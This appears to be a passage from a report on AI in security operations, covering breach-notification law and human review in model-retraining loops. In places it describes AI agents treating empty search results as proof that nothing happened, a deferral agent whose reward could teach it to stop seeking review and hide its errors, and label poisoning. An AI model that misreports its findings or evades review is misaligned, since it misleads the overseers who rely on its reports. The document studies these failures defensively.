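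Rani and Shukla's second guesses are valuable for this purpose, because a SOC that prepared for the likely next moves of both suggested groups would have prepared for the right one in 22 of their 30 cases. In the other eight, it would have been looking for the wrong attacker. The guess should therefore add checks to the normal investigation and never remove any. An analyst who stops looking for fraud because the AI has suggested a spy agency could miss a payroll theft.

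Many of the best defences need no attribution. In the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, changing the default passwords on security tools was the most effective step, and it worked whichever of the five groups the agent was imitating. Dividing the network also protected it against all five. A small SOC with limited time would probably gain more from these steps than from a better guess about who the attacker is.

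A provisional attribution becomes dangerous when it leaves the SOC. Other companies' AI systems may read what a security team publishes, and Qian's experiments suggest that one sentence saying "probably APT28" could be enough to change their conclusions. The team might later mistake those conclusions for independent confirmation of its own guess. It can reduce the risk by giving the campaign a neutral label, such as "Cluster 14", and recording the suspected groups separately, with the evidence for and against each.

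## Notifying a breach: the legal judgements and who answers for them

A company can keep a doubtful attribution private, but it may have to report the breach within days, whoever the attacker was. The report is often due while analysts are still working out what the intruder read. Someone has to make several legal judgements on incomplete facts, and a regulator may later disagree with any of those judgements.

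### The judgements behind a notice

Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without permission. A strange login is not necessarily a breach, since an intruder who guesses a password and gets no further may not have caused one. Ransomware that locks the payroll files probably has, even if nobody copied them, because the company can no longer use the data.

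The GDPR's deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation to establish this. Booking.com reported a breach on 7 February 2019 in which criminals had obtained the details of more than 4,000 customers. The Dutch regulator decided that the company had been aware since 13 January and fined it €475,000 for reporting 22 days late.

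AI makes it harder to settle when a company became aware of a breach. Suppose software reports on Saturday night that an intruder has copied a payroll file, but nobody reads the report until Monday. The company could argue that it became aware on Monday. A regulator could answer that a company relying on software to investigate should have somebody on duty to read the results. In their guidance, the authorities expect organisations to detect breaches and bring them promptly to management, which supports the regulator's argument.

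Counting files is not enough to work out whose data the intruder saw. A personnel mailbox may contain details of former employees, rejected applicants and spouses named on pension forms. If the logs are incomplete, someone also has to decide whether to assume that the intruder read everything.

How serious the risk is depends on who is affected as well as what data leaked. A leaked home address is a nuisance for most employees, but it could endanger one who is hiding from a violent former partner. In guidance from 2021, the European authorities describe a case in which an intruder had been secretly forwarding a retailer's email. The retailer warned only the ten employees whose more detailed pay records had leaked, but the authorities thought the risk was high enough to require warning all the affected employees.

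### The main rules in late 2026

These judgements determine which rules apply and who has to hear about the breach.

| Rule | What triggers it | First deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | The data protection authority |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | "Without undue delay" | The people affected |
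| NIS2 directive | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification | The national cybersecurity authority or response team |
| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | An incident that is material to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material | The public |
| CIRCIA (final rule not yet issued) | A substantial incident at a critical-infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA |

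An organisation that reports a breach under the GDPR describes what happened, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and its response. It can supply this information in stages. It does not have to notify the people affected if, for example, strong encryption made the stolen data unreadable.

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive and covers sectors such as energy, health and transport. It takes effect through national laws, which many countries were late to pass. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The 24-hour warning needs to include little more than whether the incident looks malicious and whether it could affect other countries. A final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

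In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce major events. It requires companies that file the form to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the breach, but it must decide without unreasonable delay. It can postpone the filing only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Five financial industry associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the item, so companies should check the current text.

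Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it depends on a detailed rule from CISA. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that CISA had already missed a legal deadline for the rule. CISA then missed its September target and sent the final text to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), which describes the reporting deadlines as fixed and the scope as still open. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the text was still awaiting review on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, organisations report to CISA under CIRCIA voluntarily.

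Reporting duties can also overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says that one incident at a utility can require reports to several US agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

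### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's breach rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data and privacy laws. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator, and would have to notify it only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk. That threshold already applies to warning the people affected.

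The lawyer Tim Hickman welcomed the extra day but expected it to make "very little difference for most companies", because a first report can only be very general anyway (White & Case, 2026). The higher threshold is a much larger change. Suppose an organisation has 100 breaches in a year, of which 40 are unlikely to harm anyone, 50 carry some risk and 10 carry a high risk. It now has to report 60 of them to the regulator, but under the proposal it would have to report only the 10 high-risk ones.

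Mistakes about risk would also become harder to catch. Today, if the organisation wrongly classes two of the ten high-risk breaches as ordinary, it still reports them to the regulator, which can order it to warn the people affected. Under the proposal, neither the regulator nor those people would hear about the two breaches. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, keeps the duty to document every breach, but that record would help catch the mistakes only if the regulator asked to see it.

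The same draft provides for official lists of circumstances that are, or are not, likely to create a high risk. Software could compare a breach with such a list in seconds. But the draft keeps the duty to assess each breach individually, so a match with the list would not replace that assessment.

The EU's data protection authorities support both the longer, 96-hour deadline and the higher threshold, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), but replaced the Commission's planned EU-wide reporting portal with one in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position,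 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position and is aiming to vote in February 2027, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*. The two institutions must then negotiate, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

### One mailbox, several deadlines

In a hypothetical case, an American electricity company has shares listed in New York and a subsidiary in Belgium. On Monday at 09:00, software flags a login to the subsidiary's personnel mailbox and ends the session. At 15:00, an analyst confirms that an intruder read messages there. The mailbox holds 3,000 records about 2,600 people, including bank details for 1,800 of them and sickness notes for 250.

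| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 15:00 | NIS2 warning, if the incident is significant |
| Thursday, 15:00 | GDPR report to the Belgian authority, and the NIS2 notification if the incident is significant |
| Friday, 15:00 | The GDPR report, if the 96-hour rule were already law |
| The following Tuesday | Form 8-K, if the company decides on Wednesday that the incident is material |

The company counts the GDPR deadline from 15:00, but a strict regulator might say the company was aware at 09:00. Sending the report before 09:00 on Thursday would avoid the argument. CIRCIA imposes no deadline yet. If its rule were in force, the company would have to work out whether the rule covered a foreign subsidiary's mailbox. A covered company that paid a ransom at noon on Thursday would have to report the payment by noon on Friday.

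The GDPR judgement is fairly easy because bank details and sickness notes together make a high risk likely, so the subsidiary should tell both the regulator and its staff. Whether NIS2 requires notification is more debatable, since the power stations are running normally but fraud against 1,800 employees might count as considerable damage to other people. Investors would probably not consider the incident important unless the mailbox also revealed, for example, that the chief executive was about to leave.

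Software can do much of the work, but several decisions need a responsible person.

| Software can | A responsible person decides |
|---|---|
| Record each event and count down to each deadline | When the company became aware, and which laws apply |
| Search the mailbox, remove duplicates and count records by type | Whether to assume the intruder read messages that the logs do not cover |
| List possible harms and compare earlier cases | Whether the risk is high or the incident material |
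| Draft notices in Dutch, French and English | What to say, and what to leave out for now |
| Send the approved text and keep the receipt | Whether to release it |

The reviewer should check reassuring sentences in the draft especially carefully. "We have no evidence that anyone misused your data" may be true only because nobody looked, or someone searched the wrong dates. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing had happened. If a notice repeats that mistake, 1,800 people could decide not to call their banks.

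Human approval is more practical for breach notices than for account suspensions. The company may send only a few notices a year, and the reviewer has hours to telephone the personnel manager, read the messages and consult a lawyer. Repeated requests and lack of time, which undermine approval elsewhere, are therefore much smaller problems. The company can use invented incidents to give reviewers more practice.

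An organisation that fails to notify under the GDPR risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authorised person signs Form 8-K on the company's behalf, and the company can face legal action if the filing misleads investors. A software supplier might owe the company compensation under their contract, but that would not excuse a late report.

### Late, false and excessive notices

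Late notices harm people who could have protected themselves. The Finnish regulator found that Vastaamo, a psychotherapy provider, must have known of a breach in March 2019 but did not report it until September 2020. The following month, an extortionist began emailing patients and threatening to publish their therapy notes. An earlier warning would have given patients time to prepare and seek help, though it could not have recovered the notes. The regulator fined Vastaamo €608,000.

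A false notice can spread quickly even if the organisation corrects it the next day. In August 2018, the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI about what looked like an attempt to break into its voter database, and the news soon became public. About a day later, the committee said the fake login page it had found was part of a security test it had not authorised. People made that mistake, so human approval doesn't guarantee that a notice is true.

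Excessive notices are accurate but unnecessary. Someone who receives five letters about harmless incidents may throw away a sixth about a stolen bank account number. In 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies not to use Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material, because investors might assume that every Item 1.05 filing described a serious breach.

A company can correct a public notice but cannot fully undo its effects. Employees who closed their bank accounts in response do not get the time back, shareholders who sold at a low price cannot reclaim their shares, and copies of the first announcement stay online. The notice may also alert the intruder before analysts have found every account the intruder controls.

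The case for letting machines act first used the threshold *C* / (*C* + *L*), which also helps to compare recipients of a notice. Here *C* is the cost of a false notice, and *L* is the loss from waiting for confirmation if the breach is real. Suppose a false letter wastes an hour of each of the 2,600 people's time, which at €25 an hour comes to €65,000. If the breach is real, writing a few days sooner saves them €90,000 in fraud. Writing at once is better if the chance of a breach exceeds 65,000 / 155,000, or about 42%.

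A private report to the regulator costs far less to withdraw. If sending and withdrawing one costs €1,000 in staff time, and missing the deadline would cost €20,000 in penalties and legal fees, the threshold is 1,000 / 21,000, or about 5%. These amounts are illustrative, but evidence too weak to justify a letter to employees can justify a confidential report to a regulator.

### The case for automatic notification

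The main argument for automating breach notices is that the people who decide whether to send them often have reasons to stay silent. A breach may expose a security chief's mistakes, reduce an executive's bonus or threaten a pending sale of the company. They can nearly always use uncertainty as an excuse to ask for another day of investigation.

Uber is a well-known example of people deciding not to report a breach promptly. In 2016, hackers copied data about 57 million of its riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for people who report security flaws, and did not tell the public until a year later. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, its former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

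Companies can also play down a breach when they report it. In October 2024 the SEC announced a $4 million penalty against Unisys, an IT company. The SEC said that Unisys described its cyber risks to investors as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Requiring an executive to approve the wording would not have prevented this and might have caused it.

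Software has no financial motive to hide a breach and isn't delayed by staff absences, but the company chooses and configures it. An executive who wants to hide breaches could raise the reporting threshold, switch the system off or describe the incident as something else, much as Uber treated an extortion payment as a reward. Automation makes concealment harder only if changes to the reporting rule leave a record that the executive cannot delete, and if someone independent, such as an auditor or the board, reads it.

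### An automatic preliminary report

A compromise is to let software send the regulator a short preliminary report, while a person approves the full report and everything that goes to the public. The law already accepts brief first reports, since NIS2's 24-hour warning contains hardly any detail and the GDPR lets organisations provide information in stages. If first reports are as general as Hickman describes, a standard form would leave out little.

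For the personnel mailbox, software could start a 72-hour countdown and prepare the form when the analyst confirms the intrusion on Monday at 15:00. A named manager could then send the form, change it, or record a reason for not reporting. After 48 hours without a decision, the software would call the manager's deputy. If there was still no decision by 09:00 on Thursday, six hours before the deadline, it would send the form automatically. The form would give the time of the intrusion, the system involved, the types of data, the approximate number of people affected and a contact. It would not name an attacker or include reassurances about the consequences.

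The company would then meet its deadline even if the manager was ill and the deputy missed the call. If the login turned out to be an authorised test, the company could withdraw the report. The European authorities' guidance says that reporting an incident that proves not to be a breach carries no penalty, and NIS2 says that notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

The choice of trigger affects how many unnecessary reports the regulator receives and how many breaches go unreported. Suppose software suspends 1,000 accounts a year, and in 50 of those cases an intruder has read personal data. Reporting every suspension would send the regulator 950 unnecessary reports. If the software instead reported only when the logs indicated that someone had opened personal data, it might pick out 48 of the 50 breaches and 20 of the other cases. The regulator would then receive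 at most 68 reports, and the manager would have nearly three days to stop the 20 false ones. The software would still miss two breaches, so analysts could not treat the lack of a report as proof that nothing was reportable.

Staff might come to rely on the automatic report and stop making the decision themselves. The company can check this by counting how many reports go out without any human involvement. One or two a year would suggest that the safeguard is working, but if most go out that way, staff are not judging most breaches. Regulators could ask for the same figure, and could require a full report from a named person within a few days of any automatic one.

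Attackers may try to exploit the system as well. In November 2023, the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not disclosed the attack. If a convincing fake intrusion could trigger a public announcement, criminals could threaten a company with one or bet on its share price falling. A confidential report gives them much less leverage.

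For the same reason, software should not file Form 8-K by itself. The filing is public at once, traders act on it within seconds, and the deadline begins only when the company decides that the incident is material. Software can keep the company from putting off that decision, for example by notifying the board if three business days pass after discovery and nobody has recorded a decision and the reasons for it. Letters to employees should also wait for a person's approval, but automatic steps such as signing employees out and requiring new passwords can protect them sooner.

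The preliminary report works better against delay than against concealment. A manager who wants to hide a breach can still record a false reason for not reporting it. But the record includes a name and a date, so an investigator who found it would know whom to question.

### How well AI makes these judgements

The experiments on AI analysts described earlier tested triage, investigation and attribution. None measured how well a model determines whether a breach is reportable, when an organisation became aware of it, how much risk it poses to people, or whether investors would consider it material.

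The tests by Jajodia and colleagues give some reason for caution about the facts in a notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every answer right in only about a third of incidents, so a notice that draws on a dozen findings could easily contain a mistake if nobody checks them. Current models are probably better, but a model that closes the original alert as harmless will never reach the question of notification.

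Researchers could test the legal judgements directly. The European authorities' 2021 guidance contains 18 example breaches with the authorities' own answers about whom to notify. Eighteen examples are too few for a reliable score, and models have probably seen the answers in training. A better study would take the files of real incidents as they stood after 24 hours and have experienced lawyers, a model, and lawyers using the model each decide independently whom to notify. It should count missed and needless notifications separately, because they harm different people.

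It should also measure how often the lawyers disagree with one another, since judgements about risk and materiality are usually open to dispute. If two lawyers disagree in a third of cases, a model that agrees with a typical lawyer in two-thirds of cases may be judging about as well as they do.

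## How human review feeds model retraining

A security operations center (SOC) can use each review twice, first to settle a case and then as an example for training the next version of the model. Retraining on these reviews can remove a false alarm that has wasted analysts' time for months. But a model trained on the past decisions of lawyers or analysts learns their mistakes along with their expertise. If analysts have wrongly dismissed a kind of attack, the model can learn to ignore it, and its measured accuracy can stay perfect if it is tested against those same decisions.

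*AI2*, a 2016 paper by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, described a system from MIT and the company PatternEx that repeated this loop every day. Software flagged unusual events in logs, analysts marked which were attacks, and a model learned from their answers. On average, the system's detection rate was 3.41 times that of the search for unusual events alone. MIT News reported that, in a test on 3.6 billion log lines from three months, the system detected 85% of attacks and cut false positives by a factor of five.

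### One retraining cycle

Suppose the accountant's login from São Paulo is one of 1,000 alerts in a week. A full cycle might run as follows.

1. The model scores each alert for the chance that it is an attack.
2. The software sends alerts above a threshold to analysts and closes the rest. It also sends them a few of the closed alerts, chosen at random.
3. An analyst records a verdict and a reason, such as "owner confirmed by telephone that she is travelling".
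4. A second analyst checks some of the verdicts, and the SOC corrects any that later events have disproved.
5. Engineers retrain the model on the corrected labels.
6. They test it on alerts from a later period than any it was trained on.
7. If it does at least as well as the current model, they release it and keep a copy of the old one.

The reason an analyst records affects what the model should learn. If she writes only "harmless", the next version may treat every login from São Paulo as harmless. If she mentions the trip, engineers can store it as an exception that ends when the accountant flies home. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on the steps of past investigations, such as which evidence an analyst asked for. In a study with 13 people who were not security experts, the assistant's suggestions improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the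 time per alert by 24%. The investigations it learned from came from simulated analysts, so the study doesn't show how well the method captures real expertise.

Testing on later data prevents a common mistake that inflates test scores. One intrusion can set off more than a thousand alerts, as the database break-in did. If engineers divide those alerts at random between training and testing, the model is tested on alerts very similar to those it was trained on. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues therefore recommends splitting the data by date and reporting how performance declines over time.

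Over repeated retraining cycles, the model increasingly determines its own training data. In the first cycle, analysts may have judged every alert. Later, they see mainly what the previous version scored as suspicious. If they have cleared the same nightly backup 30 times, the next version gives it a low score, and they can spend the time on less familiar alerts. But the SOC then stops collecting labels about backups, and it may not notice when an intruder starts copying files at the same hour.

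### A deployment at Sophos

Sophos, a company that runs a SOC for other organisations, has used this kind of loop on live alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation. Over six months, the model processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before any analyst saw them. It wrongly closed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation.

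The model relies mostly on running counts of what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers. If analysts start investigating a certain type of alert this morning, its scores can rise within about five minutes without retraining, which takes about 26 minutes. A wrong verdict can therefore do harm through these counts and again later through the training data.

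Turcotte and colleagues took two precautions against training the model on its own decisions. They excluded alerts the system had closed from the training data, which removed 728,834 of 1,202,868 alerts in one six-month set. They also sent analysts a sample of the alerts the system would otherwise have closed, with every alert type represented equally. The 1.36% estimate comes from this sample.

Engineers need to correct for the precautions' side effects. About 13% of the original alerts led to an investigation, compared with 34% of those left for training. A model trained on that mixture without adjustment would tend to overestimate how often alerts deserve attention. The sample has a similar distortion because rare types of alert count as much as common ones, so calculating an overall error rate requires weighting each type by its real frequency.

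In all but two cases, an attack behind a wrongly closed alert also set off other alerts that the system judged correctly. In the other two, analysts had mislabelled alerts. The result is strong evidence that software can learn to reproduce a SOC's triage decisions at scale, although all three authors worked on a system that Sophos uses commercially. It is weaker evidence about attacks that analysts fail to recognise, because the audit counts an error only if a reviewer notices it.

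### Active learning

Reviewers can label only a small share of alerts, so a SOC has to choose which ones to send them. In active learning, software selects the alerts whose labels should improve the model most. The simplest version picks alerts near the decision threshold. If the model flags everything scored above 0.5, a label for an alert scored at 0.49 may shift the model's decision boundary, while a label for one scored at 0.01 will probably change nothing.

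Asking reviewers only about the alerts closest to the threshold works badly when attacks are rare, because most of those alerts are harmless and the model may get hardly any new examples of attacks. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each batch of questions between the alerts closest to the threshold and those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be attacks. The system sends questions only when the overall pattern of scores shifts, and it updates the model once it has at least 32 answers.

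Ndichu and colleagues tested the method on two public security datasets in which about 1% of events or fewer were malicious. Compared with a model that was never updated, it reduced false alarms by 43% on one dataset and 21% on the other. It needed roughly a quarter as many labels on the first dataset, and a fifth as many on the second, as a system that requested labels for random alerts at regular intervals. But the share of attacks it caught was about ten percentage points lower. Whether the method is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does, and for most SOCs the additional missed attacks would probably outweigh the benefits. The labels came from the datasets themselves, so the experiment did not account for tired or mistaken analysts.

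Active learning also produces a biased sample by design. A SOC that estimates the model's error rate from the hardest alerts will overestimate it, and a SOC that reviews only high-scoring alerts will miss attacks that scored low.

### Learning to defer

Unlike active learning, which picks cases for what they can teach the model, learning to defer picks cases according to who should decide them. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes the aim as calling on a person when the person is likely to be right and the machine is likely to fail. It expresses this as a total penalty for errors, which training tries to reduce. Each case adds the penalty for the machine's error if the machine decides, or for the person's error if the machine defers.

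Suppose the model has a 20% chance of misjudging a login and an analyst has a 10% chance. If their errors are equally harmful and the analyst's time is not a constraint, the model should pass the login to the analyst. On a second login, the model has a 30% chance of error, but confusing logs give the analyst a 50% chance, so the model should decide that case itself. A simple confidence threshold would send the second login to the analyst before the first, even though the analyst is more likely than the model to misjudge it.

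To learn how to assign cases to reviewers, software needs records of how well they judge different kinds of case, and it has to allow for their limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies this approach to fraud alerts. One model flags suspicious cases and a second assigns them within the limits of reviewers' workloads. Training data for the second model is hard to get in a SOC, because usually only one analyst judges each alert and nobody checks the judgment.

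### Analysts' feedback as a reward

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose those that bring the highest total reward over time. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, L2DHF, that uses analysts' answers as the reward. In L2DHF, a fixed model assigns each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. A second model, the agent, either accepts that priority or defers the alert to an analyst.

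When the agent defers an alert to an analyst and she changes its priority, the agent earns 9 points if the alert was actually critical, and 7, 5, 3 or 1 for successively lower levels. It loses 5 points if she agrees with the first model, because deferring wasted her time, and gets 0 if it doesn't defer. The system also stores every alert an analyst has judged and applies her answer to any later alert that matches.

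Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks with about 400 alerts an hour. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for review and needed 1 to 4.5 minutes per alert. The researchers used two public network datasets and compared L2DHF with the first model alone and with a fixed rule that deferred an alert when too few of the model's four parts agreed.

| Critical alerts given the right priority | UNSW-NB15 data | CICIDS2017 data |
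|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixed deferral rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| L2DHF, among alerts the agent handled | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share of critical alerts the agent handled | 99.7% | 63% |

The perfect score leaves out more than a third of the critical alerts, because the analyst ran out of time before the agent reached them. Those alerts kept the first model's priority, so L2DHF's accuracy on all critical alerts in the second set was about 86%, still far better than 60%. Some of the gain may come from sorting alerts by severity before passing them to the agent, which a SOC could do without reinforcement learning. Deferrals fell over time from 16 an hour to 10 on the first set, but stayed at 13 on the second.

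The simulated analyst was always right, and the first model was never retrained. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes and that the system would store those mistakes with no way to revise them. They suggest having several analysts approve an answer before the system stores it, or having experts audit the store regularly.

The reward itself also deserves scrutiny. Let *q* be the chance that the first model has given a critical alert the wrong priority. Looking only at the immediate reward, deferring is worthwhile if

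9*q* > 5(1 − *q*), or equivalently *q* > 5/14 ≈ 36%.

At a 30% chance of such an error, the agent would do better to leave the alert alone, which few security managers would accept. A SOC can change the numbers, which Jalalvand and colleagues did not try to optimize. The zero for not deferring is harder to fix. No analyst looks at those alerts, so the agent gets the same zero whether it spares the analyst a false alarm or lets an attack through.

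A careless reviewer would also teach the agent to stop asking for review. Suppose the first model is wrong about half of the critical alerts that the agent defers. If the reviewer corrects every error, the agent's average reward is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 5 = 2. If she notices only half of the errors, the average is 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.5, and the agent learns not to defer such alerts. The number of deferrals would then fall, making the first model look as if it had improved when it hadn't.

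Retraining a model with correct rewards can still make it worse at handling unfamiliar attacks. Canale trained a small triage model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the known answers in a simulation instead of analysts' opinions. For attack types not seen in training, the share of alerts the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86% across all six runs. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced the figure to 13%. A SOC that tested the reinforcement-trained model only on familiar attacks could have missed the increase.

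### When missed attacks become training data

A retraining loop can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are attacks. The model closes 800 alerts, including 10 attacks, and sends the other 200 to reviewers, who recognise 36 of the 40 attacks among them. The SOC stores every closed alert as harmless, including the 10 attacks the model closed.

| | Alerts | Real attacks | Stored as attacks | Attacks stored as harmless |
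|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by the model | 800 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Judged by reviewers | 200 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 36 | 14 |

Recall is the share of attacks that a system finds. The model and the reviewers together found 36 of 50 attacks, or 72%. The SOC has only those 36 on record, and the model flagged all of them, so the model's measured recall is 100%. The 14 missed attacks enter the training data as examples of harmless activity.

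This simplified example assumes that each new version closes the same share of attacks as were labelled harmless in the previous cycle's data, and that reviewers always recognise 90% of the attacks they see.

| Cycle | Attacks the model sends to reviewers | Attacks found | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 100% |
| 2 | 72% | 65% | 100% |
| 3 | 65% | 58% | 100% |
| 6 | 47% | 43% | 100% |

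Real models do not reproduce proportions so exactly, and a good one may detect an attack despite a few bad labels. But the SOC's own records would not reveal the decline. Its analysts would see fewer attacks each month and might conclude that the company had become safer.

Leaving closed alerts out of training, as Sophos does, keeps the 10 wrong labels out but not the reviewers' four. It also gives the model no chance to learn from those 10 attacks. Someone has to examine a random sample of the closed alerts. The chance that a sample of *n* contains none of the 10 attacks is roughly

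(1 − *n*/800)<sup>10</sup>.

With 200 alerts, this is about 5.6%. The exact figure is slightly lower because each alert can be drawn only once. A sample of 206 alerts is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. The sample has to be random, because analysts who choose the closed alerts that look most suspicious may find more attacks but cannot calculate how many remain.

An audit of that size would double the reviewers' work, since they had only 200 alerts to review. The SOC could instead check 50 closed alerts a week. If every week were like this one, it would have a 48% chance of finding a missed attack in any given week and more than a 90% chance within four weeks. It could also use the checks to estimate the total number of missed attacks. If analysts check 200 of the 800 closed alerts and find two attacks, they can multiply by four to estimate that there are about eight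 in all, though an estimate based on only two attacks is rough.

Random audits work here because one in 80 closed alerts is an attack. In a SOC where the rate is closer to one in 30,000, simulated attacks reveal missed detections much sooner. Random audits are still useful there because they can uncover routine mistakes and keep supplying labels for the kinds of alerts the model normally closes.

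### Copied and outdated labels

An audit cannot catch a model's errors if the auditor copies its verdicts. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed nearly half of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared. An audit that displayed the verdict would record those emails as correctly cleared. Automation bias would make the auditor's agreement look like independent confirmation, and retraining on the result would make the model more confident in its error.

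The remedy is a blind second review, in which an analyst sees the evidence but neither the model's verdict nor the first reviewer's. In the example of 1,000 alerts, blind reviewers who recognised 90% of attacks would find three or four of the four attacks that the first reviewers missed. They would find fewer if the evidence were misleading, because it could mislead both reviewers in the same way. Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to verdicts on which several analysts agree, but agreement is useful evidence only if the analysts did not see one another's answers.

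A correct label can also become out of date. Analysts may correctly mark a remote-support program as harmless in March, when only the IT department uses it. If criminals adopt the program in June, those labels will teach the model to treat their use of it as harmless too. Turcotte and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the model recent investigation rates instead of fixed facts about particular addresses or users. The March labels would have dropped out of a 30-day count by June, but the count would reflect the new threat only if analysts saw some of the June alerts and judged them differently.

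Engineers can watch for change and retrain the model when they see it, as PACT does. PACT monitors the model's scores because the correct labels are not yet available. Ndichu and colleagues treat a shift in scores as a hint, not proof, that attacks have changed. Thousands of scores might shift because a company switched email providers, and they might not shift at all when an intruder imitates an employee's routine.

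Attackers could also try to corrupt the labels. They might trigger the same harmless-looking alert for weeks until analysts dismissed it by habit, then use it as cover for a real attack. Turcotte and colleagues consider this a low risk because attackers would have to fool the analysts consistently, and they expect skilled attackers to avoid setting off alerts at all. That is plausible for most criminals, but a patient intruder who already has access may have less trouble fooling the analysts, especially if nobody reviews the alerts the model has learned to close.

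### One mistake, repeated automatically

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a damaging feedback failure. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person. A human reviewer later mistakenly added the image to a bank of content linked to criminal organisations. Meta's software automatically removes copies of banked images, and it removed the user's post in January 2022.

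The bank is a list of digital fingerprints and does not retrain, but it repeats human decisions as L2DHF's store of past answers does. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered the bank, but this did not prevent the error. The software removed other copies of the image, and 215 users appealed. Reviewers accepted 210 of the appeals (98%), but the image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing it. The five rejections must have been wrong too, since all the users had posted the same image.

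Meta had a system for catching such errors. The successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team around the time of the removal, but nobody had reviewed the image by the time the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on the users who had posted them.

Each successful appeal reversed one removal but left the decision that caused it uncorrected. A better system would link every automatic action to the labels behind it. When a reviewer accepted an appeal, the system would restore the post, correct the stored label, and find every other action that depended on that label. If the label had already entered the training data, engineers would remove it and test whether the current model repeated the mistake.

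Repeated successful appeals should also pause the automatic action while someone investigates. If Meta had paused the cartoon's removal after eight of the first ten appeals succeeded, most of the 215 users would not have had to appeal. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes such an "appeals circuit breaker", which some teams used and others were expected to adopt. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks under each policy because it thought the figures could mislead without context. But outsiders need some measure of error to judge whether the circuit breaker works, and Meta could have published the context too.

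Appeals help identify mistaken decisions, but they are weak evidence that a decision was correct. Some wrongly suspended users never appeal, so a suspension should not be labeled "correct" just because no one appealed it. A rejected appeal doesn't prove the original decision was correct either, since five appeals in the cartoon case were wrongly rejected.

### Testing and undoing a release

Some labels become more accurate if the SOC waits before training on them. A customer may report a week later that an alert the analyst dismissed was part of a theft, and a full investigation of a successful attack can take months. Turcotte and colleagues found that customers had reported most mislabelled alerts, and analysts had corrected them, before the next training run. But a SOC that used only fully confirmed labels would always be training on old attacks. It can give provisional verdicts less weight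 in training and replace them when the outcome is known, provided that it records where each label came from.

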